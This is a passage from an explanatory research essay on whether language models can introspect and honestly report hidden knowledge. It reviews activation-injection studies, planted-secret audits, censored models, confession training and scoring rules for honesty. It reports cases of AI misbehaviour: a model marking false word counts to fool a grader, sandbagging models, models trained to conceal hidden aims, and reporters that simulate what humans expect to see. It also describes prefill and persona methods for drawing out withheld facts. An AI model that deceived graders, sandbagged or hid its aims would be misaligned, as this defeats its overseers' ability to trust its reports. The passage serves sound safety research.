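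With the most favourable prompt, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' readings from a late layer favoured "programming" in 99.9% of the trials where that concept had been injected, and "death" in 89% of its trials. The readings never identified "cats" or "bread". Overall, they carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that this may show only that traces of the injection persisted, not that the model recognised them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. Their readings identified the concept best under a prompt where the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

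A model's report that "something has changed" can be accurate and useful even if the model doesn't correctly name what changed. But an owner who wants to know what the vault's AI is representing needs the content, and a confident wrong answer such as "apple" would be worse than no answer. The evidence that open models can report the content correctly is weak.

### Tampering or just an odd prompt?

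An injection makes a model's state unusual, but so do other things. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something odd is going on" are true in exactly the same trials, so the success rate can't show which one the model's reports track.

Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which only the prompt was odd. In these "gaslight" trials, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it, but they left its activations unchanged. A model that detects interventions in its activations should report no injection in these trials. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections fairly well, but they also often reported an injection in the gaslight trials.

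The researchers then offered a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose the injection option too often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices and failed with three. None of the three models could reliably tell whether the cause was in the text or in the activations.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when they injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and falsely told it that they had retrained its weights to favour that concept. The model did about as well as when they described the injection correctly, so its answer doesn't seem to depend on the kind of change made.

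But an out-of-place word in the text isn't always enough to set off a report. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model's acknowledgement of the instructions read "Bread." instead of "Ok.", yet without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect one. Zou and colleagues also put the concept's name in the list of ten words without injecting anything, and the models seldom picked it out. These oddities are milder than an order to be obsessed with bread, so the results don't refute Singh and colleagues.

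Zou and colleagues also reject the assumption that detecting an anomaly rules out introspection. They argue that a model that detects a change inside itself has introspective access if its report meets Lindsey's conditions. Singh and colleagues argue that even success with three choices wouldn't establish second-order computation, because a model might learn to recognise the signature of an injection without monitoring itself.

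An alarm that sounds for both tampering and strange prompts would still be useful in the vault, but the owner couldn't take it as evidence of tampering until they had checked the AI's prompts.

### Denying what the middle layers detect

Some models that deny detecting a change inside them still carry an internal signal of it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The injection was off by then, so the model had to rely on what it had stored while processing that message. The probability it gave to "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so its answers alone would suggest that it had noticed nothing.

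The researchers then read the middle layers with the logit lens, which works like the Jacobian lens but leaves out the Jacobian and so treats each layer as if it were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

They also added a document to the prompt. It explained how information from a model's earlier internal states reaches its later processing and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

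This could be another bias towards "yes" that appears in the middle layers. Lederman and Mahowald checked for that in the models they tested. In trials where the models had denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as without an injection. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", an injection made "yes" less likely. The signal is therefore specific to the detection question, at least compared with simple factual ones. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls, however, answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted towards "yes", by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, they shifted more than answers to the question about injections.

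### Where the "no" comes from

Macar and colleagues traced the denial to parts of Gemma they call gates, which are active by default and push the model towards "no". An injection activates very many other parts, each of which responds weakly to certain kinds of change and suppresses the gates. If the suppression is strong enough, the model answers "yes". When they reset the main gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Intervening on the parts that push most directly towards "yes" made no noticeable difference.

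They found these parts with a separately trained approximation of the network, which may differ from what the network does. Zou and colleagues looked instead at attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, and found a similar arrangement. A group of 32 heads, 3–4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two later heads influenced which word it named. The researchers then gave each group activations from an injection at a different word. The models named the later heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the 32 heads' word in only 3–5%. When the researchers gave the 32 heads their normal values, the models often answered "none" even though the later heads still carried the injection's location.

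The default "no" seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues examined each stage of training for another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The model first became able to tell whether a thought had been injected after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training only on the preferred answers didn't produce this ability. None of this training was about injections, and the pairs could be about almost any subject. Training on the pairs mostly stopped the model from falsely claiming to detect a thought, which made its "yes" informative.

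The same training also seems to suppress true reports. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that is responsible for refusing requests. At an injection strength of 2, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and detection with the right concept named from 4.6% to 24.1%. False claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. The increase in detection is so large partly because the injection was weak. At strength 4, the ordinary model already detected about 39% of injections.

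They also trained one small addition to the network on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points without any false claims. It also worked for injections at layers after the addition, which suggests that it mostly made the model more likely to report what it could already detect. Training a model to report injections differs from finding an untrained ability, but this result makes it harder to treat a low score as a measure of what a model can detect.

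No prompt brings out the ability in every model. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen's best result, 84%, came from meaningless filler text together with a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model could answer that question from the concept's prominence alone, without detecting any intervention. Failure on a single prompt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, and the highest-scoring prompt may be measuring something else.

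Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models for Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. He also examined how far models deny mental states because they identify as AIs, and how much can be explained without introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that outsiders can't examine in this way. Since open models produce similar behaviour for less interesting reasons, he argues that researchers at AI companies now have to show that their models are different.

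That is a fair requirement for the claim that models have a general capacity to inspect themselves. The narrower claim that some models can detect some injected changes has better support, particularly from the experiments in which the model has to say where the change is.

### Is the denial dishonest?

A model that correctly reports an injected concept such as "bread" has not reported a belief about the world, because a concept isn't a proposition. Lindsey suggests trying injections that represent whole propositions, which would be closer to what ELK needs. Even then, a model that reliably reported an injected belief might not report the beliefs it forms by itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that a model can't report some of the representations it uses, and the patterns researchers inject may be ones it can report.

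The belief that a model could be honest or dishonest about in these experiments is whether someone has injected a thought. If its best guess is yes and it says no, the answer is dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, whatever the reason. But a "yes" in layer 60 isn't necessarily the model's best guess. The last layers may be weighing that signal against other information, such as how rarely anyone alters a model's activations. They may also be producing a denial that the model learned because people preferred assistants that don't claim to have thoughts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, three possible explanations for the "no": such training, a scarcity of training text that shows an AI introspecting, or a tendency to answer no to any unfamiliar question.

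None of the three involves an intention to hide anything, and the experiments gave the models no reason to. A researcher could distinguish a habit from a real doubt by asking for a decision that depends on the injection but doesn't require the model to claim that it has thoughts. For example, the model could choose which of two calculations to repeat after an injection had disturbed one of them. If it usually chose the disturbed one while denying that it had noticed anything, the network would be using information that its answer left out. Asking the model to choose one label out of ten already partly does this.

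For the person asking, an honest mistake and a habitual denial have the same effect. Suppose a researcher injects a thought in half of the trials. The published rates determine how likely an injection is after each answer:

| Model | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance of an injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% | Near 100% | 47% |
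| The same, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 60% | 50% |
| The same, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 98% | 38% |

A "yes" from the ordinary Gemma model is strong evidence, but its "no" barely changes the original 50% probability. Removing the refusal direction makes "no" more informative and "yes" less so. The less informative "yes" is a bigger problem when tampering is rare. If someone tampered with the vault's AI on one night in 1,000, a model with the second row's error rates would raise more than 100 false alarms for each case of tampering it caught.

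## Do models trained to disclose planted secrets become honest reporters?

If training can teach a model to deny what its middle layers detect, other training might teach it to report it. To test this, researchers plant a fact, habit or hidden aim in a model, train or prompt the model to disclose it, and compare its report with what they planted.

A model that scores high on disclosing planted secrets may have learned to report what it knows, or it may have learned which confessions its trainers reward. Even a model that honestly discloses a planted secret might still fail to disclose something it worked out for itself, such as where the diamond is.

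### Three models with secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to use a secret while denying that they had one. One model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", that never appears in its prompt or training data. Another receives a question and an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in three sentences, but won't reveal it. A third gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

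The researchers checked that the models used their secrets. They then asked a smaller language model, the auditor, to guess the secret from a transcript and the output of some method for drawing it out.

The best methods needed no access to the model's activations. In one, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next line instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor found the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The methods did much worse on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, although asking for it in another language helped.

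Readings of the activations, including the logit lens, usually helped the auditor too, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not reveal the secret at that moment. In an earlier version of the experiment, the readings were unrealistically effective on the secret word. The models with a secret word or gender had trained on little besides their secrets, which biased their activations towards those secrets. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

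A completed sentence shows that the model has the information, but not that the model is an honest reporter, because the researcher wrote the words that admit to a secret.

### Models that censor

Some models conceal information without having been trained to do so for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open models from Chinese developers, which often refuse to answer questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they seem to know more than they usually reveal.

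The researchers wrote 90 test questions, collected over 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and used a different model to check them. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as disclosed if the replies stated it more often than they contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small model, disclosed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about subjects unrelated to the censored topics, it disclosed 73%. Since the examples didn't supply the facts, the model must already have had them.

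The fine-tuning may not have worked by making the model more honest, though. Training on ordinary chat also made the answers more truthful, perhaps because it undid some of the censorship training. Putting 16 truthful answers in the prompt worked well too, but much of the benefit remained when unrelated chat replaced them. Another effective method had the model continue a document that criticised a censored AI's answer and then introduced an "Unbiased AI". As that character, the model gave facts that it withheld as the assistant. None of the methods removed every falsehood.

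The methods that work best on planted secrets may not work best on other secrets. Starting the model's reply for it worked on both planted secrets and the censored models. But having the model write the user's next line, one of the best methods for planted secrets, made both main censored models less honest than they were when simply asked.

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the models classified it almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking could detect the falsehoods, but when asked whether its own last response contained anything inaccurate or biased, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

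### One adapter for hundreds of models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single add-on that makes many different models describe their own habits. They started with Llama 3.3 70B and worked as follows:

1. **Plant habits.** Fine-tune separate copies of the model, each with a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. The main version drew on about 600 copies.
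2. **Write the reports.** Pair general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, with a first-person description of that copy's habit.
3. **Train one adapter.** Attach the same small add-on, A, to every copy and adjust it until each copy gives its own description.
4. **Discourage invention.** Apply the adapter to copies held back from the earlier training, have another model score the reports for accuracy, and train the adapter to prefer the more accurate ones.

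If Δᵢ is the fine-tuning that planted habit i, step 3 minimises the average of

−log P(yᵢ | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

where M is the original model, x the question and yᵢ the correct description. Only A changes. Because the same A has to produce a different answer for each copy, it can't simply memorise one confession. The difference between the answers has to come from Δᵢ, which is some evidence that the reports are grounded in what the copies learned.

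The main test was *AuditBench*, whose 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. *AuditBench* planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. A language model acting as investigator questions each model with the help of one extra tool, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right.

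| Extra tool | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | *AuditBench* |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% | *AuditBench* |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% | *AuditBench* |
| Best tool that uses the model's internals | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Best earlier tool of any kind | 53% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Introspection adapter | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |

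Shenoy and colleagues report a six-point lead for the adapter, but *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for its best tool, which would reduce the lead to one point. The adapter is at least as good as anything else in the table. It gave a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter also worked on models very different from those used to train it. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in cipher. A program condensed the adapter's reports on each model into five guesses, which included the right behaviour in 57.8% of runs. Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model while hiding this aim. It reported 16 of the resulting behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported trying to get a high score.

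### Confessions to the wrong thing

According to Shenoy and colleagues, models with the adapter tend to report having one of the habits used in training even when they have none of them. This is especially true of the original Llama model.

Two models from the UK's AI Security Institute had learned to underperform deliberately on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. With a version of the adapter whose training included sandbaggers, they claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such reply raises the chance that the model giving it sandbags from 10% to only about 19%. The two models also got the details mostly wrong. They typically said that they would fail certain questions unless given a password, which was true of the sandbaggers in the adapter's training set.

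The models' reports also depend on which kinds of model the adapter was trained on. In one comparison, adding harmless role-playing models to the training set reduced correct reports on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. The AuditBench models hadn't changed, so the drop came from the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that it had learned to favor harmless answers.

Other ways of encouraging honesty can have a similar effect. When AuditBench steered models' activations towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. To detect this, a test needs to score ordinary models as well as models with secrets.

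### A separate reward for confessing

Developers can train for disclosure without planting a secret. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a "confession", after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgments. Training rewards the answer and the confession separately, so admitting to cheating earns reward for the confession without reducing the reward for the answer.

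In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. To convince the grader, it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the real count. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour and reports that the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage counts all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so if it had broken them in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its failures unconfessed. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

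The confession grader doesn't need to know the right answer, which makes the method attractive for eliciting latent knowledge. It also means that a model could learn to fool this grader too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier than fooling the grader. Let q be the chance that the grader accepts an honest confession and h the chance that it accepts a false denial. An honest confession gets more reward on average when q > h. A model that cheated on purpose can point to exactly what it did, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible one.

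In an experiment with the letter task, OpenAI used the same weak grader for answers and confessions. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more honest. By the end, it confessed nearly every time it failed.

The argument is weaker for the vault. If the fake screen has a visible rip, the grader will often reject a false denial, so h is low. If the screen is perfect, the grader might accept "nothing went wrong" 99% of the time, but accept a true account of an unfamiliar theft only 90% of the time, because some such accounts look like mistakes. Training would then favour the denial, though the model may still confess if honesty on easier cases has become a habit.

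The confessions also seem to cover actions better than motives. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. On most tests, the trained model was more likely to admit bad behaviour and count it as a failure, but on a sandbagging test it seemed to get worse. It often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so because a score above 50% would have stopped its deployment. The model that exploited a reward model's biases similarly left out its aim.

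In January 2026, Barak and colleagues proposed adding confession training to all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning for production models. This would show whether the results hold at a larger scale and keep models from learning to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

### From small errors to hidden aims

Training a model to admit factual mistakes can also teach it to admit something more serious. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on just 770 short conversations. In each, the model answers a school-level question, and half of the answers are wrong. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

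They tested the model on long tasks in which its instructions included an aim and an order to keep it secret. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors only on American Airlines, even though that cost far more. In another, it had to secretly share the user's location.

When questioned afterwards, the original model never admitted to a hidden aim. The trained model nearly always did, and it made a false admission in at most 1% of cases where it had no such aim. Its F1 score was 0.98, where

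F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of admissions that were true, and recall is the share of hidden aims the model admitted to. When asked further questions, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details across the four tasks, while the original model revealed none.

Li and colleagues then changed the training data to find out what made the difference:

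| What the model learned to do | Did it then disclose hidden aims? |
|---|---|
| Give false answers and admit them | Yes |
| Admit false answers that someone else had written for it | Much less |
| Say whether its answer was true, against its own belief | Hardly at all |
| Say whether its answer matched its own belief, even if the belief was wrong | To a large extent |

The last two rows are based on difficult questions that the model got wrong in all ten trials, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Both versions contained equal numbers of admissions and denials in the same words, so practice at confessing can't explain the difference. The benefit depended on whether the admission matched what the model believed, which is the best evidence here that the training affected honesty itself.

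But these hidden aims were written in the prompt, so the model could report them by reading it. It reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. It may also have disclosed its aims partly because training made it less likely to follow system instructions. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system's, the trained model followed the system's 61% of the time, compared with 72% before training. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the disclosures but wasn't the main cause. They also warn that their results may not apply to aims a model acquires in training, which it might not be able to put into words.

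Starting the reply for the model had a different weakness, which was that the model also repeated cover stories from the prompt. When Li and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, the model revealed every detail of the hidden aims. When the prompt also supplied an innocent cover story, the model mentioned it in 97–100% of trials, and the share of true details fell by 40–48 percentage points on three of the four tasks. After training, GPT-4.1 used such stories in only 10–32% of trials.

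### Does the model consult itself?

If a confession draws on the activations behind the original behaviour, the model that acted should confess better than another model that only reads the transcript. Li and colleagues came close to testing this when they had GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks and asked the trained model about the transcripts. The trained model detected hidden aims almost as well as when it had done the tasks itself, but it recovered fewer details and cover stories misled it more easily. Any suitably trained model could therefore produce much of the confession from the prompt and transcript alone.

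Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can use the activations from its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They had not yet tested whether this makes a model's confessions about its own answers more accurate than its confessions about another model's answers. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning before its answer, but this doesn't show whether the model used the activations or reread the answer.

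The habits that introspection adapters report are not written in the prompt, so these reports are better evidence of self-knowledge. Shenoy and colleagues also removed many explicit mentions of the habits from the training conversations, so the copies couldn't simply repeat a description they had read. Even a very small adapter on a single layer of Qwen3-14B reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. This suggests the copies already had most of the relevant information and the adapter mainly got them to report it. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

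Some AuditBench models could be recalling their training documents when they report a planted behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents about their behaviour and with milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models trained on demonstrations and with stronger training against confessing. The difference in training against confessing explains part of that gap, but the models trained on documents also confessed more readily in general. A model trained on documents that say it favours Russia can repeat this without examining how it answers questions about foreign policy. Singh and colleagues raise the same possibility about planted decision weights.

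Training on one kind of self-report may not improve others. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained Gemma 3 27B to detect injected concepts. They injected each concept only while the model read the prompt, so the injection couldn't directly push the model's reply towards a word. The trained model detected every injection of new concepts, with no false alarms. But when asked to name the concept, it was right in only 2.6% of the trials with an injection, compared with 0% for the original model.

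A second version, also trained to name the injected concepts, correctly named 84.6% of new ones. It still seemed unable to use the concepts it could name. When asked whether an injected concept was living or nonliving, it answered "living" for concrete, symbols and spears, though the researchers tried only a handful of concepts on this question. In a larger test, neither kind of training significantly improved the model's ability to think about a concept on request while copying out a sentence. The detection training seems to have made the model good at detecting injected concepts without giving it a general ability to examine its own states.

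This result differs from Li and colleagues' success with hidden aims, but the two are compatible. Li and colleagues' model could already read its instructions, so training only had to get it to disclose them, whereas Thompson and colleagues' model needed an ability that detection training didn't give it. Confession training should therefore help most when a model can already put the secret into words.

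Atkinson and colleagues' method could show whether a report and a behaviour share a cause. In their accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting, while in the inaccurate ones layer 38 mattered most for reporting and layer 49 for choosing. Running the same comparison on models with an introspection adapter would help show which confessions come from the habit they describe.

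### From planted habits to ordinary knowledge

A developer would most like to know what a model picked up by accident during a long training process. *AuditBench* warns that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a network, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more gradually. Cywiński and colleagues similarly expect that secrets acquired over several stages of training could be spread more widely through the network.

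Shenoy and colleagues normally train the adapter on copies of an original model, then use it to find behaviours added later. To test one step in this direction, they used an AuditBench model as the original, so every copy had its hidden behaviour throughout the adapter's training, but none of the training reports mentioned it. For two such behaviours, models with the adapter gave correct descriptions in 8% and 10% of replies. When the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards, the figures were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, they were zero.

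The adapter can therefore reveal a behaviour that was there from the start, although less often. This is encouraging because training on reports that left the behaviour out could have taught the model to treat it as normal and never mention it. But even these behaviours came from deliberate fine-tuning. The censored models' knowledge is closer to ordinary knowledge, since they presumably learned the facts from human-written text, but their developers trained them to suppress it.

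In all these experiments, somebody could write the correct confession, because people already knew about the fire risks, the protests in Tiananmen Square and the price of the flights. The vault's AI might know about a theft that no human could describe, so nobody could plant that knowledge or write the correct report. Training on secrets that people can describe could still help if it made the AI willing to say whatever it could put into words, but it could also teach the AI to confess only to the kinds of theft its trainers had thought of.

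## How can a report be checked when nobody knows the answer?

When nobody can plant the answer in advance, the vault's owner has to judge the AI's report by some substitute for the truth. Researchers have proposed several. To be useful for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a substitute must favour an honest reporter over a human simulator on at least some nights when the video would fool a viewer.

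### From known answers to unknown ones

Perez and Long (2023) want evidence about whether AI systems are conscious or feel pain, which nobody can check directly. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, they propose training a model on questions about itself that researchers can answer, such as how accurate it is on some topic, which tools it can use, or whether it looks for wheels when deciding if a picture shows a car. The researchers would leave whole categories of question out of training and test the model on those. If it answered them accurately, they would have some reason to trust its answers to questions nobody can check.

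The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. This kind of transfer can fail, as it did for the model that learned to detect injected concepts but could almost never name them.

A model might also answer the training questions without examining itself. To prevent this, Perez and Long would remove text about the model from its training data and limit its step-by-step reasoning so that it can't test itself and report the result. They would also train a control model on ordinary facts and on similar questions that aren't about itself, such as questions about the average accuracy on a school mathematics test rather than its own accuracy. Suppose the first model answers "yes" to an uncheckable question 60% of the time and the control does so 20% of the time, so the odds of a "yes" are 1.5 and 0.25, a ratio of 6. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the training on self-knowledge made no difference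 to the answer.

A human simulator could pass the test on the held-out categories by predicting what researchers would conclude after measuring the model's accuracy. This is the ambiguity behind Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem. The control doesn't remove it, because training a model on questions about itself may also teach it what researchers expect a self-report to sound like.

Perez and Long suggest training many variants of the model, for instance by changing the order of the training examples, and giving more weight to reports on which the variants agree. But variants that had all learned to simulate the same people would also agree.

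They also suggest showing the model evidence against its report and measuring how readily it abandons the report, compared with its other beliefs. Someone who has just stubbed a toe still believes they are in pain after reading an argument that people feel none. But Slocum and colleagues' models defended false facts learned from invented documents, so a belief that resists counterevidence doesn't necessarily come from introspection.

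Counterevidence could be more useful in the vault example. On a night when the diamond is safe, a researcher could show the AI a forged police report that thieves have it. A reporter that simulates a trusting viewer would change its answer to "gone", while a direct translator should keep saying "in the room" if the AI has strong enough evidence that the diamond is there. The test would not catch a reporter that simulates the researcher, who knows the police report is fake.

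### Answers that fit together

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) deals with models whose answers people can't check directly, such as a chess program that plays better than any human. It uses groups of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a thief can't be more likely to take the diamond by midnight than by dawn. If the AI says 30% for midnight and 20% for dawn, the owner can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing what will happen. The paper found inconsistencies of this kind in every setting it examined.

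Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the owner asks ten pairs of yes-or-no questions, and in each pair exactly one answer should be "yes". An AI that answers at random gets a consistent pair half the time, so its chance of passing all ten is 1 in 1,024. A human simulator passes every time, because its answers all describe the same ordinary night:

| Question | What is true | Human simulator |
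|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on its pedestal? | No | Yes |
| Has anyone carried it out of the room? | Yes | No |
| Does the camera show the real room? | No | Yes |
| Is the pedestal as heavy as it was yesterday? | No | Yes |
| Should the owner call the insurer? | Yes | No |

Every answer in the last column is false, yet none contradicts another. More questions would only add detail to the story. The owner could show that the story is false by weighing the pedestal, but that would check an answer against a measurement rather than against other answers.

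When a model is asked about itself, even contradictory answers are hard to interpret. Perez and Long point out that a model's states may differ between contexts, so two conflicting self-reports could both be true. They also compare an inconsistent model to a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain". The parrot may well feel pain, but its words are not evidence either way.

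Some researchers use consistency to train models as well as to test them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), an algorithm searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and it performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart.

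*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that the missing supervision comes from what the pre-trained model learned from its original training text. Such methods look for the set of answers to which that model assigns the highest probability as a whole. This should work well when the training text makes the true answers fit together best. But Farquhar and colleagues' objection applies too, because a viewer's beliefs may fit together just as well.

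### Paying for honesty when the truth comes out later

Forecasters can be honest before anyone knows the answer if they expect somebody to learn it eventually. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, explain that strictly proper scoring rules are meant for such cases, such as a forecast of whether a share index will rise next week. The payments that Herrmann and Levinstein described are 1 minus the penalty in one of these rules, the Brier score. The penalty for announcing a probability x is (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the expected penalty is

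p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (x − p)² is smallest when x = p. For an AI that is 70% confident that the diamond is in the room:

| Announced probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The rule encourages honesty only about the event that decides the score. Suppose the AI assigns a 5% probability to the diamond being in the room and a 99% probability to a viewer recording that it is. If the owner later opens the vault and scores the AI against what she finds, its best announcement is 5%. If she scores it against the viewer's record, she would reward it for becoming a human simulator, because the expected penalty is about 0.01 for announcing 99% and about 0.89 for announcing 5%.

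### Scoring one witness against another

If nobody will ever learn the answer, the questioner can compare a report with somebody else's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a method called peer prediction. Each person reports what they observed, and the system uses that report to predict another person's. It then scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule.

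Suppose two appraisers examine a diamond that is equally likely to be real or fake. Each judges it correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An appraiser who thinks it is real should expect the other to think so too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For one who thinks it is fake, the probability that the other thinks it is real is 0.32. The system therefore treats the report "real" as a forecast of 68% that the other will say "real", and "fake" as a forecast of 32%. An appraiser who thinks the diamond is real then expects these Brier penalties:

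| The other appraiser | Penalty for saying "real" | Penalty for saying "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Always says "real" | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither appraiser gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. But always saying "real" is also an equilibrium here, and it leaves them both better off than honesty does, without either having to look at the diamond.

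Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people expected. As described in Goel (2023), in *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, each person gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. In its basic form, the score of someone who gives answer k is

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

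Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is the share this person predicted, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The sum rewards accurate predictions and is at most zero. The other term is positive if answer k was more common than people predicted.

Suppose 30 of 100 guards say that the diamond is fake and 70 say that it is real, and the geometric mean of their predictions is 15% for "fake" and 84% for "real". Using natural logarithms, the first term gives log(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69 to those who said "fake" and log(0.70 / 0.84) = −0.18 to those who said "real". The minority answer gets the higher score because it was more common than the guards predicted. The score rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A guard who thinks the diamond is fake will usually predict more "fake" answers than a guard who thinks it is real.

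Researchers have applied the Bayesian truth serum to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts, according to an MIT laboratory's page on the method.

In the vault, ten human simulators would all say "in the room" and could all predict that the others would too. Each would then score zero, the same as ten honest reporters who made the same prediction on a quiet night. If one honest reporter among the simulators said "gone", it could score highly because the others hadn't expected that answer, but so could a broken reporter that said "gone" for no reason. The theory shows that a reporter does best by being honest when the others are honest too, so the owner can't use it to tell whether the group as a whole is honest.

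### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. One model answers a question, and a separate, often much smaller model, called the expert, uses that answer to predict what another model said. The answering model's score is

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

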